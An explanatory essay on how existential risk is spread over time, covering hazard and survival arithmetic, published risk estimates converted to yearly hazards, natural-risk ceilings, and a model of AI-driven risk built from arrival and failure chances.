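# When an existential catastrophe would come: how the risk is spread over time and what that means for priorities

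## What it means to date an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020) recounts in *The Precipice* that the atomic bomb led political leaders and scientists to take seriously the possibility that a war might end humanity, and that later writers added engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence to the list of possible causes. Philosophers and forecasters now estimate the risk, but they disagree about how large it is and how it is spread over time. Some think nearly all of it lies in a few centuries around the present, after which humanity will be either ruined or safe. Others think some risk will remain for as long as there are people.

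A full answer to when an existential catastrophe would come is a timing distribution, which gives a probability for each possible date and a probability that the catastrophe never comes. Constructing one requires first deciding which events count as existential catastrophes and which moment in such an event is its date.

### Which events count

The Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even extinction, seemingly the easy case, needs some care. Humanity will eventually die out anyway because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. And if other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience replaced *Homo sapiens*, the end of the species need not be a loss.

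Greaves lists several existential catastrophes that would leave people alive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave survivors living at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support, without bringing humanity's end any closer. These catastrophes count towards existential risk but not extinction risk, so a person's estimate of extinction risk should be lower than their estimate of existential risk.

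The other boundary is whether humanity recovers. *High risk, low reward* opens with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Rebuilding after the smaller war would take centuries, but if the survivors did rebuild, the war would have been a global catastrophe and not an existential one. Ord leaves out "new dark ages" for the same reason. He also warns against treating the chance of nuclear war as the chance of humanity's end, because the chance of war has to be multiplied by the chance that the war would end humanity.

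"Permanent" has to mean something like "very probably permanent", since nobody can observe permanence at the time. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. She still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because it moves most of the probability from very good futures to very bad ones. If someone did overthrow the dictatorship, she would describe the history as a catastrophe followed by an equally large stroke of luck.

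### Which moment is the date

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. The smoke stays for years and cools the Earth, harvests fail, and billions of people far from any bomb may starve. If the last survivors die too, the catastrophe could be dated to the war, to the last death, or to some point in between when recovery became impossible.

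The gap is longer for slower processes. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, gives a small example. Manufacturers had almost stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but people would not know for about a century whether they had avoided real harm.

The choice can matter a good deal for a forecast with a deadline. Suppose the outcome becomes unavoidable in 2095 and the last person dies in 2130. Someone who dates the catastrophe by the point of no return counts it towards the risk before 2100, while someone who dates it by the last death does not, even though they agree about everything that happens. The last-death convention does not work for a permanent dictatorship, since people may live under the regime for as long as they would have lived anyway.

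The moment of discovery is also a poor choice of date. In Greaves's "secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and most people keep a reasonable hope of overthrowing it. Only the inner circle knows that its technology has made this impossible. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and the later discovery only reveals it. To reach this verdict, Greaves asks what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. She admits that one could resist the intuition. If she is right, people in her example could still be debating the risk of an existential catastrophe in the coming century after it had already happened.

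"Unavoidable" needs a limit too, or the date could be pushed back indefinitely. Helping a stranger across a road might, through untraceable effects on who gets born, lead to a tyranny a century later. If physics is deterministic, the outcome was in one sense fixed from the start. But if the word is read too strictly, nothing is ever unavoidable, since Greaves notes that a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity. The usable reading relies on ordinary descriptions of the world and sets the date at the point when there is realistically almost no way back.

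That is still vague, perhaps by years or decades, but it is a better default than the date of the last death, at least for anyone deciding what to work on, because effort after the point of no return comes too late. A forecast of "extinction by 2100", however, most naturally refers to the last death, so a reader should check which event each forecast dates before comparing two of them.

### Hazard, survival and "never"

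The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year or century, given that none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that one has happened by a given date. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls the hazard "period risk" and argues that confusing the two misleads people about the size of the change they are discussing.

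To get from one to the other, multiply the chances of surviving each period. Write h₁ for the hazard in this century, h₂ for the next, and so on. The probability of surviving t centuries is

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S(t). With a hazard of 10% this century and 1% in the next, survival through both has probability 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, so the cumulative risk is 10.9%. If the hazard is the same number r in every century, the product shortens to (1 − r) raised to the power t.

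The probability that the catastrophe happens in century t is S(t − 1) × hₜ, the probability of surviving through century t − 1 times the hazard in century t. Even if the hazard is constant, this probability is lower for later centuries, because the catastrophe may already have happened.

The probability that the catastrophe never comes is the limit of S(t) as t grows. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, makes this limit zero. The limit can be above zero only if the hazard falls fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. For example, if the hazard is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance that the catastrophe never comes is about 81%.

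The future is finite, so "never" means reaching its natural end without a catastrophe. Under a constant hazard, that is still very unlikely unless the hazard is tiny. In Thorstad's example, even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving for a billion years, roughly as long as Earth stays habitable, requires a hazard below two in a million per century.

### A dangerous window or a continuing risk

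The two rival views differ on how the hazard changes over time. According to one, humanity is in an acute window, a limited period lasting from years to a few centuries in which the hazard is far higher than afterwards. According to the other, a hazard large enough to matter continues into the far future. The later hazard is the hazard per century that remains after a window ends, and much of the disagreement is about how small it will be.

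The acute window has an older name, the "time of perils", which writers usually trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan suggested that civilisations on many planets may discover science, gain the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn restraint and survive this period or perish. He thought humanity's time of perils would last a few centuries. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had made a statistical estimate of humanity's lifespan by assuming that there is nothing special about the present. Sagan thought humanity's near-term prospects were worse than Gott's figures implied, but that its long-term prospects were better if it survived the near term.

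Ord opened his first chapter with Sagan's passage and renamed the period "the Precipice". He dates its start to the first atomic test and expects it to last a few centuries at most. He argues that a risk as large as he estimates (about one in six this century) is unsustainable, because humanity will either reduce it or be destroyed by it. Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum entry *Time of perils*, goes further and thinks it quite likely that the hazard will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives.

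Ord's argument does not establish whether the period ends in safety or catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at one in six per century, catastrophe would probably end the period, since humanity would have only about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Expecting safety afterwards therefore requires a reason to think the hazard will fall, beyond the argument that the period cannot last long.

*High risk, low reward* gives formulas for the two shapes. In its "Simple Model", which it takes from Ord, every century has the same hazard r, and the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. In its time-of-perils model, the hazard is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower r_l. The chance of surviving the window and i centuries beyond it is (1 − r)ᴺ × (1 − r_l)ⁱ. The two views differ only in N and r_l, which nobody can observe yet.

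### Three questions that people run together

"The risk is concentrated now" can mean that the hazard is high now, that most of the total risk falls soon, or that the median date is early.

The median date is the date by which the cumulative risk reaches one half. If the total risk stays below one half, there is no median date, but there is still a conditional median, which is the median date among only those futures in which a catastrophe happens.

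Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard is 10% this century and 1% in each of the next hundred centuries. This century then looks like an acute window, with ten times the hazard of any later century, but most of the risk still falls later. Humanity has a 90% chance of reaching the later period, and its hundred centuries carry a combined risk of about 63%, so the probability of a catastrophe in that period is about 57%, against 10% this century. The chance of surviving all 101 centuries is about 33%. The median date is nearly six thousand years away.

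Changing the numbers changes the answers separately:

| Invented hazard per century | Falls this century | Falls in the next hundred | Survival through all 101 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% now, then 1% | 10% | 57% | 33% | about 5,950 years away |
| 10% now, then 0.01% | 10% | 0.9% | 89% | none |
| 60% now, then 0.01% | 60% | 0.4% | 40% | this century |
| 1% throughout | 1% | 63% | 36% | about 6,900 years away |
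| 20% throughout | 20% | 80% | almost 0% | about 310 years away |

(The "none" assumes that little or no risk remains after the period in the table.)

The two cases that start at 10% have the same hazard now but differ in almost every other way. With a later hazard of 0.01%, over nine tenths of the total risk falls this century, but there is no median date because humanity will probably survive. With a flat hazard of 1%, the median date is nearly seven thousand years away. Raising only the present hazard to 10% brings it forward by less than a thousand years.

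If the hazard is 10% this century, it must then fall to about 0.12% per century for most of the risk over the next hundred centuries to lie in this one. That is a fall by a factor of roughly 85. Over a million years, the factor is about 8,500. People who say that most of the risk lies in this century are therefore making a strong claim about the later hazard, whatever they think of the present one.

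A claim that the risk comes "soon" also needs a date. If the risk is a steady 20% per century, only a fifth of the total falls in this century, but almost nine tenths falls within a thousand years. This happens without any period of elevated risk, because a constant hazard that high makes it unlikely that humanity avoids catastrophe for a thousand years. A large share of the total falling soon also doesn't mean the danger is large. If the hazard were 0.1% this century and zero afterwards, all of the risk would fall in this century.

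The questions are partly connected. If the median date comes before some deadline, at least half of the total risk must fall before that deadline, because the total cannot exceed 100%. The reverse does not follow, as the case with a 10% risk now and almost none later shows.

Two other summaries can add to the confusion. The peak year is the single most probable year, and the mean date is the probability-weighted average. A small chance of very long survival can push the mean later without limit. In the 10%-then-1% example, the peak year is the present year if the hazard is even within each century. One person could truthfully report that no year is more likely than this one, and another, using the same distribution, that the median date is almost six thousand years away.

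## Collecting the published estimates and converting them to yearly risk

Almost nobody who publishes an estimate of existential risk also estimates how that risk is spread over time. They usually give one probability with one deadline, such as 19% by 2100. This fixes only one point on the curve of cumulative risk, so many different patterns of yearly risk are consistent with it. An estimate with no deadline constrains the timing even less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the chance of avoiding extinction for some finite period differs from the chance of avoiding it in the long run, and that neither number is informative without its time scope and assumptions.

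### The dated estimates

Many of the older figures are in a database that Aird (2020) compiled while working with the research group Convergence Analysis. One that circulated for more than a decade comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, where respondents gave a median of 19% for human extinction before 2100. Their medians for single causes were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. In 2020, Ord put AI at 1 in 10 and counted nanotechnology among "other" human-made risks, which he put at 1 in 50 in total.

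The 2008 figure deserves little weight. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird (posting as MichaelA, 2020) reports that a later review counted only 13 participants in the survey. He also quotes two biosecurity researchers who objected that the organisers neither allowed for response bias nor calibrated the respondents beforehand. He suspects that people kept repeating the number because they had few alternatives, and he expected the same to happen with Ord's.

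Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the hundred years to 2120. He also estimates, with no deadline, a chance of about 1 in 2 that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential. He offers these numbers as orders of magnitude.

Other personal estimates vary widely. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. The philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk in the twenty-first century at about 1%.

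The most elaborate attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, and the rest were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons or related subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, then debated in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

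The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a "catastrophe", the medians are 20% and 9%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, explains that a catastrophe means at least a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. The organisers defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The extinction question is narrower than existential catastrophe, while the catastrophe question includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

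It is hard to say which group to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, shows that the fifth of participants who did best at this task gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% overall but 0.24% in the top fifth. But that top fifth was five people, and superforecasters may have done well at the task simply because they knew one another's views.

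Results on the short-range questions have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. The long-range forecasts are also four years old. Participants last changed them in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

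The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the "concerned" participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These figures are useful for describing the two camps, but they can't be used to estimate what people in general believe because participants were selected for their disagreement.

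### What Ord's two figures imply

If humanity has a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding every catastrophe, the total risk is also about 1 in 2. The 1 in 6 risk over the next century is then a third of that total, and the other two thirds come later.

This assumes that every future in which humanity falls short of its potential contains an existential catastrophe. But Ord describes success as something close to the best future open to humanity, and people might avoid every catastrophe and still settle for much less. If that happened in a tenth of all futures, the total risk would be 40%, and the next century's share of that risk would rise to about 42%.

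Ord's figures place two thirds of the total risk after the next century, but they don't determine how long that later danger lasts. If humanity survives the next century, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 40%. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, it would add up to 40% in about another 280 years, and would then have to drop to almost nothing. At 1% per century, reaching 40% would take about five thousand years.

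### From a deadline to a yearly hazard

Estimates with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly hazards. Suppose the cumulative risk over n years is P, and the hazard has the same value h in every year. The chance of surviving all n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ, which must equal 1 − P. Solving for h gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For Ord's estimate, h = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or 0.18% a year. The tournament experts' 6% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 converts to 0.08% a year, and the superforecasters' 1% over the same period converts to 0.013% a year.

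When P is small, dividing it by n gives nearly the same answer as the formula. But for Rees's 50% over 97 years, division gives 0.52% a year and the formula gives 0.71%. The yearly risk is higher than the simple average because it applies only in years before a catastrophe has happened.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Risk | Flat yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | extinction | 500 years | 30% or more | 0.07% or more |
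| Rees, 2003 | end of present civilisation | to 2100 | 50% | 0.71% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | extinction | to 2100 | 19% | 0.23% |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | existential catastrophe | to 2100 | 1% | 0.013% |
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe | to 2120 | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | extinction | to 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | to 2100 | 1% | 0.013% |

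The last column converts the estimates to yearly risk, but they still cover different events. Aird converted eight estimates in this way and got a mean of 0.22% a year. One of them, Rees's, is for the end of present civilisation, which humanity could survive. Without it, the mean is about 0.15%.

People also make small mistakes when they reuse each other's numbers. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) subtracts Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6, treats the remaining 1 in 15 as the chance of extinction by 2100, and gets 0.08% a year. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe by 2120, which gives 0.07% a year. That difference hardly matters here, but treating existential catastrophe as extinction could matter a lot for a risk such as permanent dictatorship, which could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction.

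### What the flat rate hides

The formula assumes a constant hazard, which most of these people probably do not believe. The tournament's organisers asked separately about the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so we can partly drop the assumption. For all causes, the superforecasters' medians were 0.01%, 0.3% and 1%. For extinction from AI alone, the superforecasters' medians were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, and the AI experts' were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

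To get the hazard between two dates, divide the chance of surviving to the later date by the chance of surviving to the earlier one, and apply the same formula to the result. This gives the following yearly hazards:

| Group and cause | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all causes | 0.001% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
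| AI experts, AI | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

The superforecasters' flat average of 0.013% is roughly ten times too high for the 2020s and about right afterwards. On AI, the experts and superforecasters disagree about when the risk comes as well as how large it is. The experts' hazard is highest between 2030 and 2050 and then falls by more than a quarter, while the superforecasters' hazard is nearly five times higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. Over a third of the experts' AI risk to 2100 comes before 2050, compared with about 8% of the superforecasters'.

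Such a table is easy to overinterpret because each cell combines medians from two separate questions, and the median forecaster for 2050 may be a different person from the median forecaster for 2100.

 

Clancy also gives the hazard a starting date, in a study of whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics. He began with the tournament's forecasts of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. The biosecurity experts' medians imply a yearly risk of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% after that. The superforecasters' figures for the same periods barely change, at 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%. Clancy calls this weak evidence for a dangerous period, because there were only 14 biosecurity experts and the changes are mostly much smaller than the spread of opinion.

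His model uses a simpler pattern, in which the risk stays low until some year and then steps up. He first corrects the forecasts for the chance that transformative AI or some other upheaval changes the world before a pandemic happens. He then looks for combinations of starting date and risk level that fit the corrected answers, and chooses a start around 2037 or 2038. He assumes that nobody can build a virus capable of causing extinction before then, so the yearly extinction hazard from engineered pathogens is about zero until that date. Afterwards it is 0.0228% based on the experts' answers and 0.0002% based on the superforecasters'.

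In the experts' version, if no upheaval comes first, the hazard from 2038 adds up to about 1.4% by 2100. Someone given only that total would spread it evenly from 2023 to 2100, at 0.018% a year. That would put almost 0.3% before 2038, where Clancy has none. Extending this flat rate past 2100 would also understate his hazard by about a fifth.

In Clancy's raw figures, the experts' estimates of pandemic risk rise and then fall, but in his model the risk steps up and stays higher until something transforms civilisation. The difference is partly due to his correction. If forecasters expect AI to remake the world before 2100, a low pandemic risk after 2050 may only mean that they expect the present kind of world to be gone by then. Whether the experts foresee a temporary period of high pandemic risk therefore depends on how one interprets the low figure for the later years.

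### Eight whole curves from 2020

In September 2020 the research organisation Ought invited users of the forum LessWrong to post complete probability distributions for when an existential catastrophe would come, using its forecasting tool, Elicit. Participants gave probabilities to intervals of years up to 2120. The remaining probability went into a single bin, which combined the chance of a catastrophe after 2120 with the chance that one never comes. Participants could state the chance of no catastrophe separately in a note.

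By 26 September there were eight forecasts. Their average was a 19.3% chance of existential catastrophe before 2120, with the probability peaking in 2040. That is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.21% a year, close to Ord's figure and to the 2008 survey's. The remaining 80.7% combines catastrophes after 2120 with no catastrophe at all, so the average curve gives no information about the yearly risk after 2120.

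The participants' explanations show that the peak at 2040 is largely a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) will arrive. One participant took a forecast of AGI's arrival, multiplied it by 50% for the chance that AGI proves disastrous, and added a little for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. Another did much the same but added a short delay and lowered the 50% over time, reasoning that people would gradually learn what they were doing. A third began with Ord's 1 in 6, lowered it slightly, and gave more weight to the years in which forecasters expected AGI.

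The multiplier mostly changes the height of such a curve. The participant who used a declining multiplier had tried to average the opinions of well-informed people. Another user replied that those opinions averaged closer to 30% than 50%, and the participant conceded that 40% might have been better. Replacing a constant 50% with 30% would cut the risk from AI by two fifths and leave its peak year unchanged.

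The same participant was uneasy about the shape of their curve, which made the 2030s about seven times as likely as the 2090s. They doubted that their evidence was strong enough to justify this if the two decades started out equally likely. But the same argument would apply to the 2190s and 2290s, and accepting it every time would lead to an unreasonable distribution, a problem they left open.

One contributor to the thread held an unusually pure version of the acute-window view, putting existential risk at 8% for the 2030s, 11% for the 2040s and 25.6% for the whole century. They thought this century would contain 99% of all existential risk. After that, they expected superintelligent AI to be in firm control of civilisation and probes to be spreading between the stars. These estimates imply that humanity will probably survive.

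The participants differed in what they were forecasting. One dated the catastrophe to the moment when it becomes too late to stop, while another forecast the death of everyone. An average of such curves has no exact meaning. Nor is 2040 an independent finding, since there are only eight curves, several of them based on the same AI forecasts and one on Ord's work.

### Faults to look for

Most people who estimate existential risk already worry about it. MichaelA lists this among the reasons to distrust the estimates. It affected the tournament too. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a leading priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter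 suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. That would have raised the experts' 6% estimate, though nobody knows by how much.

The estimates are also not independent, since the people making them have often read one another's work. The tournament's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. That list may have influenced the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

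A median can also hide enormous disagreement. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero, and some people answered zero. The AI experts disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100, with answers spanning about ten orders of magnitude, so the early part of the curve is particularly uncertain. When answers vary this widely, the choice between median and mean matters a great deal. In July 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 and a mean of 8%, which convert to 0.013% and 0.10% a year.

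Metaculus also supplied two forecasts that are hard to reconcile. Its users put the chance that AI would kill more than 95% of people by 2100 at about 7%, while a separate question on extinction by 2100 stood at 2% in 2020. Both can be right only if fewer than three in ten of those AI catastrophes go on to kill the survivors, even assuming that AI is the only possible cause of extinction. A participant in the 2020 thread doubted that the share was so low and based their forecast on the 7%. Some answers in the tournament were contradictory. One participant remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible for a cumulative risk.

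The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about a million times lower. Experts with settled views are probably less affected by wording, but no one has shown how much less. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the future loses 10% of its value to misaligned AI, but Aird quotes him as saying, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

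The estimates still have some value. The two groups behind the 1% and 6% figures answered the same questions under the same rules, so the gap doesn't come from differences in wording, as a gap of that size between two unrelated surveys could.

### With and without a time limit

If respondents take a deadline seriously, removing it should raise their estimates by the risk they expect after it. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers allows a rough test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for a question with no deadline, which asked whether AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for risk within 100 years.

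Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine tenths of the risk from AI falls in the next hundred years. This is weak evidence that researchers expect the risk early, and it covers AI alone. Researchers who think AI will either go wrong fairly soon or not at all would give similar answers to both questions, but so would researchers who had one rough number in mind for "AI destroys us" and paid little attention to the deadline. Only 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers surveyed answered the undated question, so the two means may also come from different people. In addition, a few very high answers can move a mean by more than the 1.8 points between them.

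A newer poll, taken before a public event at Harvard, does not help with timing. It used an adapted version of the undated question, and the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap with the earlier poll to who chose to attend, along with changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists personal estimates from well-known people, ranging from 46% for Christiano to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that many such estimates have no time frame and rest on different ideas of "doom".

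As a more direct test, the tournament's organisers ran a follow-up survey that asked participants to assume AGI arrives by 2070 and give the chance of extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Hadshar reports superforecaster medians of 1% and 3%, which put two thirds of the risk to 2200 after 2100. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 7%, which put only a seventh after 2100. But when the organisers replaced AGI with transformative AI, defined as AI that raises world output by more than 15% within a year, the same 23 experts' medians became 3% and 5%, which put two fifths of the risk after 2100.

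## Judging whether the coming decades are unusually dangerous

Judging whether the coming decades are unusually dangerous requires a baseline. A natural choice is the risk humanity faced from asteroids, volcanic eruptions, disease and other natural threats before it built anything that could kill everyone. Nobody can measure that risk directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. Adding up the known natural threats doesn't work well either, since the list may be incomplete.

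### The natural baseline

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by using how long humanity has already lasted. If the natural hazard is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the hazard were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million, so a rate that high is very hard to believe.

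They then ask how high the hazard could be before humanity's survival became too surprising. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is 10%. At 1 in 14,000 it is about one in a million. Starting the clock 2 million years ago, with the genus *Homo*, lowers the 10% line to 1 in 870,000. (These percentages describe how surprising survival would be at a given rate. They are not the probability that the true rate is above the line.)

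All three figures are ceilings, and the true rate could be much lower. Published estimates of the present risk are higher:

| Estimate | Flat yearly hazard | Multiple of 1 in 14,000 | Multiple of 1 in 87,000 | Multiple of 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 550 | 25 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 1 in 1,260 | 11 | 70 | 690 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1 in 7,800 | 1.8 | 11 | 110 |

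Ord's figure includes catastrophes that leave people alive, so his row overstates the gap somewhat. All three estimates are still above the most cautious ceiling, but they are averages over many decades. The superforecasters' median for the years to 2030 converts to roughly 1 in 80,000 a year, close to the middle ceiling. By their estimates, the present decade may be little more dangerous than one with only natural risks, and the increase in risk comes later.

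Humanity's long survival may be weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because only a species that lasts long enough to invent fossil dating can measure how long it has lasted. If science takes a long time to develop, every species that makes this calculation will find that it has survived a long time, even if most species like it die out early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this bias in several ways. In the simplest model, the step from early humans to people capable of science happens by chance, at a constant rate. However slow that step is on average, correcting for the bias less than doubles the 1 in 87,000 ceiling and raises the 1 in 14,000 ceiling by only about a fifth. To see why, suppose that species like ours typically die out after a thousand years and need a million years to develop science. The few that develop science before dying out will have done so unusually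 early, after about a thousand years. Humans have survived for at least two hundred thousand years, so our record is still evidence against an extinction rate that high.

The correction fails if science cannot develop until a fixed time has passed, say 195,000 years. Every observer would then have a record at least that long and could learn almost nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because cultural change involves a lot of chance. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other species provide a check that depends less on human survival. Fossil estimates for mammals run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the 1 in 87,000 ceiling, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years.

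So the natural hazard is probably very low, but that result covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Modern travel, for example, could make a natural disease more dangerous than it was for scattered bands of hunters. The ceilings still help a little here. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

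The ceilings on natural risk don't limit the risk from nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times the most cautious natural ceiling. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was not a typical year.

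### How AI produces a near-term peak

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so they don't obviously make the next few decades worse than the last few. In most forecasts with a near-term peak, the peak comes from AI. Forecasters usually build it by multiplying two judgements, as several participants in the 2020 LessWrong thread did. They divide the future into periods and estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives in each one. They then estimate the chance that its arrival ends in an existential catastrophe, which may depend on the date. If aᵢ is the arrival chance for period i and fᵢ is the failure chance, then

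risk from AI in period i = aᵢ × fᵢ

and the total is the sum over all periods. Here is a case with invented numbers:

| Period | Chance that AI arrives | Chance that arrival ends in catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | 40% | 15% | 6.0% |
| Second decade | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third decade | 15% | 8% | 1.2% |
| Later | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.7% |

About 56% of the risk falls in the first decade. If the risk is spread evenly within each decade, it is about 0.62% a year in the first, 0.27% in the second and 0.13% in the third. Even in the third decade, the annual risk is nearly twenty times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk. Someone who accepted these numbers would therefore expect at least thirty years of unusual danger.

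To find out where the concentration comes from, change the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the example | Total risk | Share in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 56% |
| Halve every failure chance | 5.35% | 56% |
| Failure chance of 10% in every period | 10% | 40% |
| Arrival chance of 25% in every period | 9.5% | 39% |
| Both of these | 10% | 25% |
| Later arrival: 10%, 20%, 25%, 45% | 7.75% | 19% |

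Halving every failure chance doesn't change how the risk is spread over time, as with the multipliers in the LessWrong thread. Early arrival and a failure chance that falls over time together concentrate the risk in the first decade. In this example they matter about equally, since either one alone raises the first decade's share from 25% to about 40%.

In practice, the first decade's share of the risk probably depends more on when AI arrives than on how the failure chance changes over time. Moving the arrival chances later lowers that share to 19%, even though early AI is still the most dangerous kind. The failure chance is usually expected to fall because people will have had longer to learn how to make AI safe, but they might waste the time, or competition between developers might get worse. If the failure chances rose from 5% to 8%, 10% and 15%, the first decade's share would be about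 24%, even with the original arrival chances.

The multiplication also assumes that a catastrophe happens in the same period as the arrival, but a failure might take years to become irreversible. If a third of the failures in each period took effect one period later, the first decade's share would drop from 56% to 37%. The 56% is also a share of the risk from AI alone. If other causes added 5 percentage points of risk, all of it after the first decade, that decade's share of the combined risk would be about 38%. Finally, the multiplication assumes that a successful arrival ends the danger from AI, and whether it would is a separate question.

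### Current forecasts of when AI arrives

None of the prominent forecasts gives a date for exactly the event this method requires. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts with a narrower event it calls Automated Coder, which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this event from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete and the performance of newly released models.

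By its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project had a simpler way to estimate the date. Kokotajlo thinks AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. He estimates that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04 times, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give about 44 months.

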